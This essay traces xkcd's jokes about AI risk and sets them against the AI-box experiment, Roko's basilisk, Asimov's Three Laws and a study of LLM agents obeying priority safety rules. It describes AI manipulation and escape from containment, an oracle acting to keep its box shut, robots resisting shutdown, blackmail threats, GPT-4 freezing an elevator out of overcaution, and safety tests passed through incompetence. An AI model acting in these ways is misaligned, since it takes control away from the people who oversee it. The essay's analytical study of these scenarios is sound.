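# xkcd on AI risk, from early robot jokes to the language-model era

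## xkcd's early robots and the ideas it would later mock, up to 2014

xkcd is a webcomic that the American cartoonist Randall Munroe has drawn since September 2005, mostly about science, mathematics, programming and romance. Its people are stick figures. A new strip normally comes out three times a week, and each has a title text, an extra line that appears when a reader rests the mouse pointer on the drawing, often with a second joke or a comment by Munroe. The name stands for nothing. Munroe had picked it as a screen name because it had no meaning to grow tired of, and prefers it in lower case, according to the FAQ at xkcd.

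xkcd has a few recurring characters. Fans call the plain round-headed man Cueball and the woman with black hair Megan. Black Hat torments people for fun. *Comic series*, a page on explain xkcd, the wiki where fans transcribe and annotate the strips, describes his behavior as sociopathic.

Munroe has joked about artificial intelligence (AI) for most of xkcd's run. The jokes draw on fears of misuse, in which people do harm with an AI that obeys them, and of loss of control, in which an AI does harm against the wishes of its makers or users. The worst version of loss of control involves a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

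Munroe had some practical experience with robots. In the 2012 essay *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe recalls programming software bots for virtual tournaments and building underwater vehicles at home as a teenager, then doing an undergraduate project on robot navigation and working on robots at NASA in a first job. That job, a contract position at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, ended in late 2006, and Munroe began drawing full time.

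### Skynet, drones and a unicorn

"Genetic Algorithms" (#534, January 2009) consists of a few lines of program code and a caption. A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by imitating evolution. It generates many candidates, scores each one with a formula (the fitness function), keeps the best, varies and recombines them, and repeats. In the strip, the formula adds up penalties for a piece of navigation software, and the search favours the lowest total. According to the transcript at explain xkcd's *534: Genetic Algorithms*, a fuel stop adds 15, extra computation 8 and a water crossing 45. A giant arrow points at another line, `thisAlgorithmBecomingSkynetCost = 999999999`, which the caption advises programmers always to include. Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that sets out to exterminate humanity.

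The title text warns programmers to make sure the program doesn't "maximize instead of minimize". If a programmer reverses that setting, the search selects for high totals. Becoming Skynet adds far more to the total than anything else on the list, so the line meant to prevent it becomes the strongest reason to choose it.

Another problem with the penalty is that it is finite, so enough water crossings would outweigh it, as a reader commenting at explain xkcd worked out. The reader put the number at 22,222, but it is actually about 22 million. More seriously, the penalty does nothing unless some other part of the program can recognise a candidate that has become Skynet, and the strip leaves that part out. People who work with genetic algorithms know a milder form of the problem. The blog post *Protect yourself from genetic algorithms' surprises*, which reprints the strip, repeats a saying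 that these algorithms always reach their target and that the hard part is explaining what the target is. A careless request for a fountain pen may produce an all-terrain pencil. So the strip makes a real argument about loss of control, which is that the machine optimizes exactly what somebody wrote down, even if they wrote down the wrong thing.

"More Accurate" (#652, October 2009) goes back to *Terminator*. Cueball bursts in with a shotgun to save Sarah, the robot assassin's target in the first film. As he promises to fight for her, an explosion kills them both. The last panel shows the assassin, a flying drone, above the bomb site. In the title text, Munroe remarks that we live with "actual fleets of robot assassins patrolling the skies" and that at some point we must have entered the future.

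The explain xkcd page *652: More Accurate* objects that replacing the film's robot with a drone wouldn't work. The robot has to find its victim in a phone book, kills other women of the same name first, and operates indoors, and a drone could do none of this. That's true, but the page's other observation is more relevant here. People fly these drones by remote control or program them beforehand. The "robot assassin" of 2009 was a weapon under human command, so the strip borrows its plot from a story about loss of control but shows something closer to misuse.

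By September 2011 Munroe had moved on to chatbots. In "AI" (#948) Megan listens on her laptop to two copies of Cleverbot, a well-known chatbot at the time, talking to each other. One insists that it is a unicorn. Cueball finds this hilarious but explains that the program is "just clumsily sampling a huge database of lines people have typed". Megan says that computers can play chess and drive cars across a desert but can't hold five minutes of normal conversation. She wonders whether engineers have created someone who goes to Burning Man, the yearly festival in the Nevada desert. The title text adds that computers and Burning Man attendees both react poorly to showers.

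This is an accurate summary of 2011, but it has aged badly as a guide to which abilities would stay hard. ChatGPT came out a little over eleven years later, as explain xkcd's *948: AI* notes. The first thing the public noticed it could do was hold an ordinary conversation. Munroe returned to the *Terminator* films in April 2012 with a strip titled "Skynet" (#1046).

### "Robot Apocalypse"

Munroe gave the fullest statement of his early view a few months later in *What If?*, an illustrated prose series in which he answers readers' absurd questions with real physics. Reader Rob Lombino asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. Munroe answered that the revolt would soon be over, since every machine would either fail or "get stuck against walls".

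The essay depends on Munroe's rule that there are no technological advances. Every machine that exists in 2012 turns on people with only the abilities it already has. Experimental robots charge at the laboratory door and fall over, and the few that get through are later found in bathrooms attacking paper towel dispensers. Phones can ring unpleasantly, or vibrate off the kitchen table to try to land on a toe. Factory robots are dangerous within arm's reach, but they can't leave the floor. Anyone can escape a fighting robot by sitting on the kitchen counter, and destroy it by letting the sink overflow.

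Munroe estimates that over ten million cars are moving on American roads at any moment. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of around 30 miles an hour, which makes 100 billion hours of driving, and a year has roughly 8,800 hours. The cars' occupants would be in danger, though drivers in 2012 could still steer through a mechanical link to the wheels. Parked cars would have no way to locate people. Munroe expects "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one". Armed drones come closest to the films, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles.

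The essay's tone changes when it reaches nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display, and "the computers talking to all those people can lie". Some officers would refuse the order, but not all. Munroe then changes an assumption. Until this point, the machines have cared only about destroying people. If they also want to take over, they have to survive, and a nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse that wrecks electronics. A few bombs set off high in the atmosphere could destroy the machines, even if their attack had already doomed civilization. The essay closes by asking whether the computers have ever played tic-tac-toe, a reference to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns from the game that nobody wins a nuclear war.

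This is much less reassuring than the opening, because clumsiness wouldn't stop a machine that only has to get somebody to believe it. The rule about technology also excludes machines much more capable than those of 2012, which are what people who fear loss of control are afraid of. Munroe concedes that technology is "constantly improving". The essay is hard to fault as an answer to walking *Terminator* robots, but it doesn't address superintelligence, and Munroe doesn't claim that it does.

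The press mostly reported the funny half of Munroe's scenario. io9's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out* called the imagined revolt "pretty innocuous" and listed the appliances and cars but omitted the nuclear weapons. It also presented Munroe's time at NASA as the qualification for answering, although Munroe had written "I'm by no means an expert". Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) was more thorough. It quoted the nuclear passage at length and contrasted Munroe's view with a website's prediction that armed robots will outgrow their servitude. It still concluded that readers can probably stop worrying, which is odd because even the hopeful version of the scenario may include the end of civilization.

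### The AI-box experiment

In November 2014, Munroe would base a strip on an older argument, also about a machine that can only talk. An AI box is a sealed computer in which an AI can converse with people but cannot otherwise act on the world. It's an obvious safety measure, since people can refuse if the AI asks to be let out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who would found the forum LessWrong in 2009, kept meeting people who thought this would be enough to keep an AI safe. Outsiders call the people who later gathered around that forum, many of them worried about AI, the rationalist community.

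Yudkowsky's page on the experiment opens with a typical exchange, in which a sceptic says that the guard can always just say no and adds, "I can't imagine anything that even a transhuman could say to me" to change that. ("Transhuman" here means smarter than any human.) Yudkowsky proposed to test this by role-play in a private chat, with one person playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand never to open the box, but must stay in the conversation for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper a small sum. The AI player may not offer real-world inducements, and neither side may reveal anything afterwards except the result.

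Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let the AI out. After people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars, Yudkowsky played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Corwin's games had no time limit and Corwin approached the gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers volunteered. According to the same page, the two players got out in many of their games but not all.

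Only the participants know what happened in Yudkowsky's games. Yudkowsky (2002) explained the secrecy in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message sent after the second win. He argued that people who read a transcript would only say that they wouldn't have fallen for it, and that they will find it harder to persuade themselves that nothing would work on them if they don't know what worked on the gatekeeper. This is a decent reason, but the secrecy removes most of the experiment's value as evidence, since nobody can check whether the winning conversation resembled anything that could pass between a real AI and a real guard.

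LessWrong members raised the problem themselves. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), the user Timwi objected that the rules grant the AI player any invention it claims to have made, which could make winning trivial. Timwi also objected that a human player, unlike a boxed machine, can pressure the gatekeeper from outside the game. Other users answered that both players have to find a claimed invention believable and that the rules forbid real-world pressure. Timwi replied that no one could rationally be convinced of anything about the chat without seeing it. Another user pointed out that a published log might be fake, so even that wouldn't convince someone suspicious enough.

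Yudkowsky's five games don't establish a success rate against real guards. Even if they were a random sample, three wins out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the players were whoever happened to be interested, and the stakes were $10 and $20 in the first two games and much higher in the last three.

The games tested the claim that a resolute person can't be persuaded to open the box, however, and even one honest success counts against that claim, whatever the overall success rate. It counts more because the AI was played by a mere human. A real guard would also have to hold out for years rather than two hours. Collusion could explain the wins, but it fits poorly with the losses, which came when the money was large. On the other hand, a real guard would know that far more than a bet was at stake, and at least one gatekeeper who opened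 the box has continued to recommend boxes as a precaution that takes little effort. The games are a good reason not to rely on a guard's willpower alone, but they don't show that boxes are useless or that a superintelligence would always get out.

### Roko's basilisk

The 2014 strip also takes for granted a much stranger idea. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to build it. The argument is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of it supposedly puts a person in danger.

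Roko's argument relies on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An article on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI safety research, explains the background with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard account, tells an agent to consider only what its choice will cause. It recommends defecting, which earns more whether the other player cooperates ($15 instead of $10) or defects ($1 instead of nothing). But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice and get either $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating then seems wise, even though neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision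 theory that accounts for such links between choices, and Roko applied it to agents who live at different times.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People will one day build a superintelligence whose aim is to do what humanity, on reflection, would want.
2. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to have existed as early as possible.
3. It uses a timeless decision theory, and so it can treat its own choices as linked to those of earlier people who predicted them correctly.
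4. If people in the present can predict that it will punish those who didn't help, they have a reason to help. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes.
5. The threat works only on people who have thought of it. Those at risk are the ones who knew about the dangers of AI and gave less than everything they could spare, and a reader of the argument has just joined them.

Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI, not that everyone should obey it. Despite its noble aim, Roko argued, such an AI would end up doing something monstrous. Roko was using Yudkowsky's own decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's informal picture of a good AI.

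Most commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument. Their main reply was that once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources without making it arrive any sooner. That reply is enough for an agent that follows causal decision theory, but not quite for a timeless agent, because the purpose of timeless decision theory is to let an agent keep commitments that no longer benefit it. Yudkowsky therefore added on Reddit in 2014 that the AI would do best if people believed the threat but it never used resources to carry it out. Only someone with very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons could tell a real threat from a bluff, and nobody has that knowledge of an AI that doesn't exist.

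People can also defend themselves without knowing anything about the AI by firmly ignoring blackmail, since a threat is worth making only against someone who might give in. Nobody has proved this formally for timeless agents, as the Alignment Forum article acknowledges. But Roko's argument needs every step to hold, and the step from the AI's good aim to its cruelty is weak. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortures people could count as friendly.

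The basilisk became famous because of how Yudkowsky handled it. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied in the thread with "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", went on partly in capitals, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. In the comment, he warned readers not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. He later said that Roko's version had never seemed correct to him, but that some unknown variant might have been, and that spreading such an idea could help nobody. That explanation is compatible with the comment, but an outsider who read only the capitals could reasonably have concluded that the founder of LessWrong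 believed in the basilisk.

The ban also kept LessWrong's members from explaining on their own forum what the argument was and why they rejected it. For several years the main public account was on RationalWiki, a separate and critical site. Its editors read Roko's post as an advertisement for Yudkowsky's programme and reported that the rationalists "really do believe that". Slate introduced the basilisk to a much larger audience in July 2014, four months before Munroe put it in a title text.

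## The "AI-Box Experiment" strip, Yudkowsky's reply and the rationalists' reputation

Munroe published xkcd #1450, *AI-Box Experiment*, on November 21, 2014. Black Hat asks what's in a small box wired to a laptop. Cueball says it's the AI-box experiment and explains that a superintelligent AI "can convince anyone of anything", so people couldn't contain one that can talk to them. The box is labeled "Superintelligent AI" and "Do not open". While Cueball is still explaining, Black Hat says "Cool. Let's open it", picks up the box, opens it and shakes it.

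A small glowing star floats out of the box. "hey. i liked that box. put me back," it says in lower case. Black Hat says no. The star then fills the panel with blinding light and repeats the demand in enormous capitals, and Black Hat screams that he'll do it. The star flies back in, and the two men stare silently at the closed box.

The strip reverses Yudkowsky's role-play, in which an AI that wants to get out can use only words to persuade a gatekeeper who is trying to keep it in. Black Hat opens the box without being persuaded. The role-play couldn't test for that, because its gatekeepers had agreed to guard the box and usually had money at stake. A real box would have to be safe from everyone who can reach it, including somebody who would open it for fun. So the strip supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that a box is a weak safeguard, even if the AI inside is no genius.

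The AI doesn't really persuade anyone either. The explain xkcd article *AI-Box Experiment* suggests that the AI proves its superintelligence by winning over even Black Hat, but allows that it may have threatened him. One reader there calls it coercion, and another replies that Munroe drew special effects because he had no superintelligent argument to write down. Coercion fits the drawing better, since the AI's one attempt at persuasion is a polite request that fails.

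### The basilisk in the title text

In the title text, the speaker is trying to create a superintelligence that will "eternally torment" anybody who didn't mock "the Roko's Basilisk people". Munroe is parodying Roko's imagined AI, which would punish people who knew about it and didn't help create it.

That is a decent objection to the basilisk. If one person can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping, another can imagine one that punishes them for helping, or for not laughing, and nobody can satisfy all of them. Philosophers raise the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief could be infinite. They point out that there are many possible gods, who want different things.

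A newcomer brought this up in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the LessWrong thread about the strip. The user RowanE replied that people will build any future AI, so we know something about what it will be like and needn't assume that every AI that wants one thing has an equal and opposite counterpart. That's true, but it is far from enough to show that an AI would torture people for this particular omission, as the basilisk argument requires.

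By that standard, Munroe's AI is the more credible, because someone says he is building it. It also requires no exotic decision theory, since designing a machine to carry out a grudge is plain misuse.

It's less clear who "the Roko's Basilisk people" are. The editors at explain xkcd suggest that Munroe may have believed, in their view mistakenly, that some people were trying to build the basilisk. Roko had argued against building it. Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that in the original discussion Roko even sided with an imagined "mob with pitchforks" storming Yudkowsky's institute. If Munroe meant people who were frightened of the idea, there were some, though not many.

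### Would an AI that likes its box be safe?

The star stays in its box because it wants to. That resembles a real proposal for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and explain xkcd points readers to a paper on the subject, *Thinking Inside the Box*. People building an AI to act freely in the world and do good would have to specify exactly what counts as good, and a mistake could be disastrous. "Stay in the box and answer questions" is a much shorter instruction, so people might learn to build a safe oracle well before they learn to build a safe AI that acts freely. A guard also wouldn't have to out-argue the oracle, because it wouldn't ask to leave.

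A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that an AI that aims to stay in a box "might still want to take over the Universe". Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that an oracle that manipulates outside events so that it never has to leave is "not a very good Oracle design", because it implies setting up a second AI outside to keep the first one in.

An AI that wants to stay in its box for as long as possible has a reason to stop people from opening the lid, as Black Hat does, or throwing the laptop away. It can use its answers to do so, and the better it is at planning, the more of the world its plans will include. Another user, philh, wrote a sequel to the strip in which the AI comes out again for ten minutes and sets in motion the end of all life on earth, so that nobody can ever open the box again. A reader at explain xkcd thought the AI had already started working to stay in the box, since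 almost everyone in the strip's world seems convinced that letting it out would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's objection works against an oracle that cares where it will be in the future, but not against every oracle. A designer could try to build one that cares only about answering the current question correctly and does nothing to influence whether the box stays shut. That is harder to specify than it sounds, because every answer affects the outside world through the person who reads it, and so the proposal loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

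Munroe came back to the boxed AI a year later, in the title text of xkcd's *Isolation* (#1601, 2015). It imagines a 2060 version of the old complaint that people are too absorbed in their own entertainment to talk to each other. The "gregarious superintelligent AI, happily talking its way out of a box" is becoming a relic, and its successors are too busy with their "internal multiverse sims" to notice the boxes.

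Taken literally, these machines are closer to what an oracle's designer wants than the strip's AI is, because they have no plans to leave the box or to stay in it. They would be useless for answering questions, though. And a machine whose only goal was to run its simulations would still have a use for more computers, so it might stop being indifferent to the box once it ran short of computing power.

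### The quarrel on Reddit and LessWrong

Yudkowsky responded to the strip with a long comment on r/xkcd, the Reddit forum for fans of the comic. One LessWrong user described the comment as twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki when nobody had brought RationalWiki up.

In a passage that users copied into *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, Yudkowsky attacks RationalWiki's account of timeless decision theory. According to RationalWiki, the theory treats punishing a copy or simulation of you as punishing you. Many versions of the basilisk need an assumption like this, because the AI arrives after its victims are dead and can only torture simulations of them. Yudkowsky called RationalWiki's claim false and said that it seemed "either malicious or willfully ignorant". He wrote that timeless decision theory is "completely agnostic" about simulations and personal identity.

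He was right about the theory, because a decision theory takes what an agent cares about as given and doesn't settle whether you should care about a copy of yourself. The charge of malice is much weaker. The user XiXiDu defended RationalWiki with quotations from LessWrong's own wiki and from Roko, although others complained that XiXiDu had cut the Roko quotation misleadingly. TobyBartels thought RationalWiki's editors had made an understandable error, since Roko had described that way of reasoning without advocating it.

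Yudkowsky also denied ever having believed in the basilisk. RationalWiki's own article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him as saying the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it was "~0". He said he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do that, and asked "what kind of monster or idiot do people take me for?" TobyBartels recalled seeing the same estimate in the discussions around the strip. According to the article, Yudkowsky also called removing Roko's post "a huge mistake".

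The moderators of r/xkcd deleted Yudkowsky's comment under their "Be nice" rule. They said that the strip had not mentioned RationalWiki and that he had no reason to bring his "personal vendetta" into their forum. They also removed most of the replies, but later restored an edited version of the comment and much of the discussion.

The moderators had a point about the tone, but RationalWiki was more relevant than they allowed. A LessWrong user who searched Google for the basilisk and LessWrong found RationalWiki's article at the top and nothing by Yudkowsky on the first page. Anyone puzzled by Munroe's title text was likely to end up reading that article. But as the user V_V replied, Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had banned the subject on LessWrong for years.

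The LessWrong thread grew to 234 comments, many of them about how Yudkowsky should have behaved. One user thought his responses were always "tinged with a hint of outrage and upset", and drafted a cheerful apology for him to use instead. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for his institute. Ilya Shpitser recommended briefly telling non-experts that deleting the post had been an overreaction, but that it's reasonable to remove things that make people anxious, and that there is serious decision theory behind the basilisk just as there is quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's cat.

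Not everyone thought better manners would help. Brillyant argued that critics would use any response against Yudkowsky, taking silence as a sign that he was hiding something and a joke as a lack of remorse. Jiro argued that the problem was the policy, and that outsiders would be satisfied only if Yudkowsky allowed free discussion and denied that the basilisk "or anything like it" could be dangerous. So far, Jiro said, Yudkowsky had rejected only the specific version causing trouble.

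Jiro had the better diagnosis, and Yudkowsky's comments in the thread support it. He said the post was still up because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it", and that he would make an exception for whatever r/xkcd's moderators would tolerate. Members of LessWrong's Facebook group also reported that he had banned them without warning some months earlier. One said several of those banned had taken part in threads about Slate's article on the basilisk. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that the people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. Even if his reasons were good, this was a poor way to convince anyone that LessWrong had nothing to hide.

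Some users were annoyed with Munroe instead. One regular reader of the comic expected many people to first learn of the AI-box experiment from this strip, alongside "an unimportant, extremely speculative idea" that they were meant to laugh at. Another called the episode a missed opportunity, because a cartoonist with a massive audience had brought up the dangers of superintelligence and the attention went to an old internet drama.

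The first complaint is fair, because the AI-box experiment doesn't depend on the basilisk. But Munroe kept the basilisk out of the drawing, and Cueball states the serious argument clearly, though more strongly than Yudkowsky's games justify. As for the missed opportunity, Yudkowsky had the attention of xkcd's readers for a day and wrote twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki.

### Did the comic change the rationalists' reputation?

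Outsiders were laughing at LessWrong well before Munroe joined in. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the name was trending on Google by late 2012. In June 2014, five months before the strip and a month before Slate's article, members of the discussion site MetaFilter discussed the basilisk in a thread titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). One comment, which 61 members marked as a favorite, compared LessWrong to a religion and called its users as rational "as Objectivists are objective". Another commenter had "always assumed that LessWrong was a pretty low-key forum" about cognitive biases, and "could not have imagined this". One member objected that the discussion focused on the community at its worst.

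David Auerbach's Slate article described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. Bensinger complained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Auerbach never said how many of them believed in it. But Bensinger laid much of the blame on the ban. He also said that other sites repeated RationalWiki's reading of the basilisk as an appeal for money, although nobody had cited an example of anyone using it that way. By the time the story reached Business Insider, its moral was that readers should help the robots.

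RationalWiki remained influential for years. A blogger's introduction to the subject, *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), recommends it as "the definitive source".

The basilisk reached gossip columns in May 2018, when Elon Musk and the musician Grimes appeared as a couple at the Met Gala in New York. Musk had thought of the pun "Rococo's Basilisk", found that Grimes had used it in a music video three years earlier, and contacted her. Space.com covered the story in *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018), and Vice used it to explain the argument.

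The same year, the anthropologist Beth Singler published *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats the basilisk and the reaction to it as a case of religious thinking in a community that derides religion. Singler's references include Slate, RationalWiki and Yudkowsky's comment in the LessWrong thread about the strip, but not the strip itself. The strip's influence thus came partly from provoking Yudkowsky into making comments that others could quote.

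In 2025, The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, a fringe offshoot of the rationalist community linked to several killings, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written of coming to expect torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". Anna Salamon, who directs a rationalist training organization, told the paper that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or extinction is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year, stating their view in the title. The reporting and the book each gave outsiders much more to judge the rationalists by than a title text from 2014.

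The closest thing to a measurement of the comic's reach comes from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, which included a question about where they had read Roko's argument.

| Where they read it | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's post on LessWrong | 323 | 20.2% |
| RationalWiki | 314 | 19.6% |
| LessWrong Wiki | 234 | 14.6% |
| Word of mouth | 222 | 13.9% |
| Reddit | 171 | 10.7% |
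| A news article | 71 | 4.4% |
| xkcd | 61 | 3.8% |
| Other | 194 | 12.1% |

About five times as many survey respondents named RationalWiki as named xkcd. That probably understates the comic's role, because the strip doesn't contain Roko's argument. A reader who saw the joke and looked it up would have read the argument elsewhere, very likely at RationalWiki, and could have named that source instead. A bigger problem is that the survey reached people with some attachment to LessWrong, so it missed anyone who read the strip, decided that rationalists were ridiculous and never visited the forum.

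The survey is better evidence of whether the reputation was deserved. About 5% of those who answered thought Roko's argument was correct, 23% accepted it but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 72% rejected it. Some of the 5% may not have been serious, since eight of the 75 people in that group also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Nearly four in five respondents had never felt any anxiety about it. A few people had been badly frightened, but "freaked out" was wrong as a description of the whole community, at least by 2016.

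No available measurement isolates the comic's effect on the community's reputation. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* reports 52.2 million page views, but that total can't show what one strip did. A user asked in the 2014 thread whether the comic had caused a spike in traffic, and nobody there had a number. Even a large spike would show only that people had looked, not whether they left with a better or worse opinion. The strip spread an already popular joke to an audience that included many programmers and scientists, and any stronger claim about its effect is a guess.

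## "The Three Laws of Robotics" and "Robot Future": who commands the machines, 2015 to 2018

In "AI-Box Experiment", Black Hat starts the trouble by opening the box for fun. Over the next few years, Munroe's most serious AI strips were about what people like him would do with machines that obey them.

"The Three Laws of Robotics" (#1613, December 2015) uses the rules that Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his fiction. In order of priority, a robot may not injure a human or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". It must obey humans unless that breaks the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Munroe shortens the laws to "Don't harm humans", "Obey orders" and "Protect yourself", and explains why Asimov put them in that order by going through all six possible rankings. The transcript in explain xkcd's *1613* gives these outcomes:

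| | Order of priority | What the strip shows | Munroe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't harm humans, obey orders, protect yourself | Only the words "See Asimov's stories" | Balanced world |
| 2 | Don't harm humans, protect yourself, obey orders | Megan tells a Mars rover to explore, and it laughs and says it would die | Frustrating world |
| 3 | Obey orders, don't harm humans, protect yourself | Two armed robots fight among mushroom clouds | Killbot hellscape |
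| 4 | Obey orders, protect yourself, don't harm humans | The same fight | Killbot hellscape |
| 5 | Protect yourself, don't harm humans, obey orders | A factory robot will make cars for Cueball but will vaporize him if he tries to unplug it | Terrifying standoff |
| 6 | Protect yourself, obey orders, don't harm humans | The same fight | Killbot hellscape |

Munroe predicts a killbot hellscape in all three orderings where obeying humans outranks not harming them, regardless of where self-protection ranks. In the other three, the outcome depends on the rank of self-protection. If it comes last, it does no damage. If it comes second, robots refuse dangerous work, and if it comes first, they are willing to kill anyone who tries to switch them off.

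The strip is mainly about misuse. A robot that puts obeying orders ahead of avoiding harm is as dangerous as the orders it gets, and one reader at explain xkcd concluded that "evil humans are 100% to blame". But the danger might not require evil humans. The blog Rad Geek People's Daily says the strip is really about "game-theoretic equilibria", meaning situations that persist because nobody gains by changing course alone. If your neighbor can order a robot to kill you, you have a reason to get one too, even if you would both prefer a world without them. That would explain why Munroe drew robots fighting each other rather than hunting people.

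A 2015 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, titled *xkcd*, doubted that the third ordering has to end in a hellscape, since it's close to how existing systems already work. That's a fair point about 2015. Most machines do what they are told and have no concept of harm, and this hasn't led to disaster because most of them can't do much damage. Owners also restrict who can give the orders. A reader at explain xkcd noted that engineers put a lot of effort into making robots obey only authorized people, whereas Asimov's robots generally take orders from anyone. Putting passwords on powerful robots might prevent the free-for-all in the drawing, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever has the passwords.

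The drawing doesn't fit the sixth ordering very well. A robot that puts its own survival first would avoid exchanging missiles with another robot. It would still kill defenseless people on command, so the label may be right.

The title text returns to the fifth ordering, in which self-driving cars will happily drive you around. But if you tell them to go to a car dealership, where you might trade them in, they lock the doors and "politely ask how long humans take to starve to death". This is an overreaction by the strip's own rules, because not harming humans is the second priority, above obedience, so the car should just refuse to go. It has a reason to starve its passenger only if it expects the passenger to get rid of it some other way.

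### How the standard order fails

Munroe labels Asimov's ordering "balanced" and leaves the details to the stories, where it repeatedly goes wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), set in 2015, two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law. The selenium pool is dangerous, and the robot ends up circling it at the distance where the weak order and the strong urge to survive cancel out. One engineer has to risk his life to trigger the First Law.

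In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people remove the "through inaction" clause from a few robots because the robots keep dragging workers away from mild radiation. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The car in Munroe's title text kills in much the same way, by locking the doors and then doing nothing.

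Other stories depend on what "harm" means. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) tells people whatever they want to hear, because the truth would hurt their feelings. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy decide that the First Law covers humanity as a whole, and quietly sideline the people who oppose them. They act for humanity's good and don't rebel, but humans are no longer in charge. So Asimov had already described humans losing control under the ordering that Munroe colors green.

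*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a dialogue in which GPT-4 ran into the same difficulty. The prompt gave GPT-4 the Three Laws and had it operate an elevator during a deadly virus outbreak, while officials patrolled the streets and buildings. GPT-4 concluded that "all actions could potentially lead to some form of harm" and decided to keep the doors closed and not move. Its passengers are shut in, roughly like Munroe's car owner, although GPT-4 had the Laws in their original order and was trying to avoid harm.

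Some recent researchers have dropped the fixed ranking. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of how models handle moral dilemmas between humans and androids, uses the Three Laws as three separate scores because the strict order leads to "well-known conflicts". *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) agrees with Munroe that a safe machine must sometimes refuse an order, and that a self-driving car should wreck itself rather than hit a pedestrian. But it holds that a machine has to weigh these priorities case by case. That avoids some of Asimov's traps, but it loses some of the predictability that was the main attraction of having laws.

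### Testing models against a top-priority rule

Even a good rule is useful only if the machine follows it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) tested this on six language models. Each model steered a character around a four-by-four grid and had to reach a green square. In half of the episodes, its instructions included a safety rule marked as taking priority over all other tasks. The rule was never to step on a red tile, never to pick up a blue key, or always to pick up a yellow ball before opening a door. Each rule had four grid layouts, two in which the model could finish the task without breaking the rule and two in which it could not. There were ten trials of each combination, for a total of 1,440 episodes.

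The models' average adherence ranged from 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for o4-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash never touched the blue key, but it broke the red-tile rule in every episode. The rules made the models fail more often even where they could have obeyed and still completed the task. In one layout with an easy detour around the red tiles, adding the rule cut the success rate from 80% to 14%. Much like Asimov's robot on Mercury, many models faced with a conflict moved in loops without making progress.

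Some of the apparent obedience was due to incompetence. Llama 4 Scout left the blue key alone 95% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick only 30%, but Potham found that Scout was bad at picking things up. All six models kept the yellow-ball rule every time, which Potham suggests may be because it requires an action instead of forbidding one. Another explanation is that the ball was behind a locked door in two of that rule's four layouts, so a model that never opened anything got a perfect score.

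These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones plan much better, so the 14% is probably out of date. The problem with Scout still applies, because when a model passes a safety test through clumsiness, the result is weak evidence about how a more capable successor would behave.

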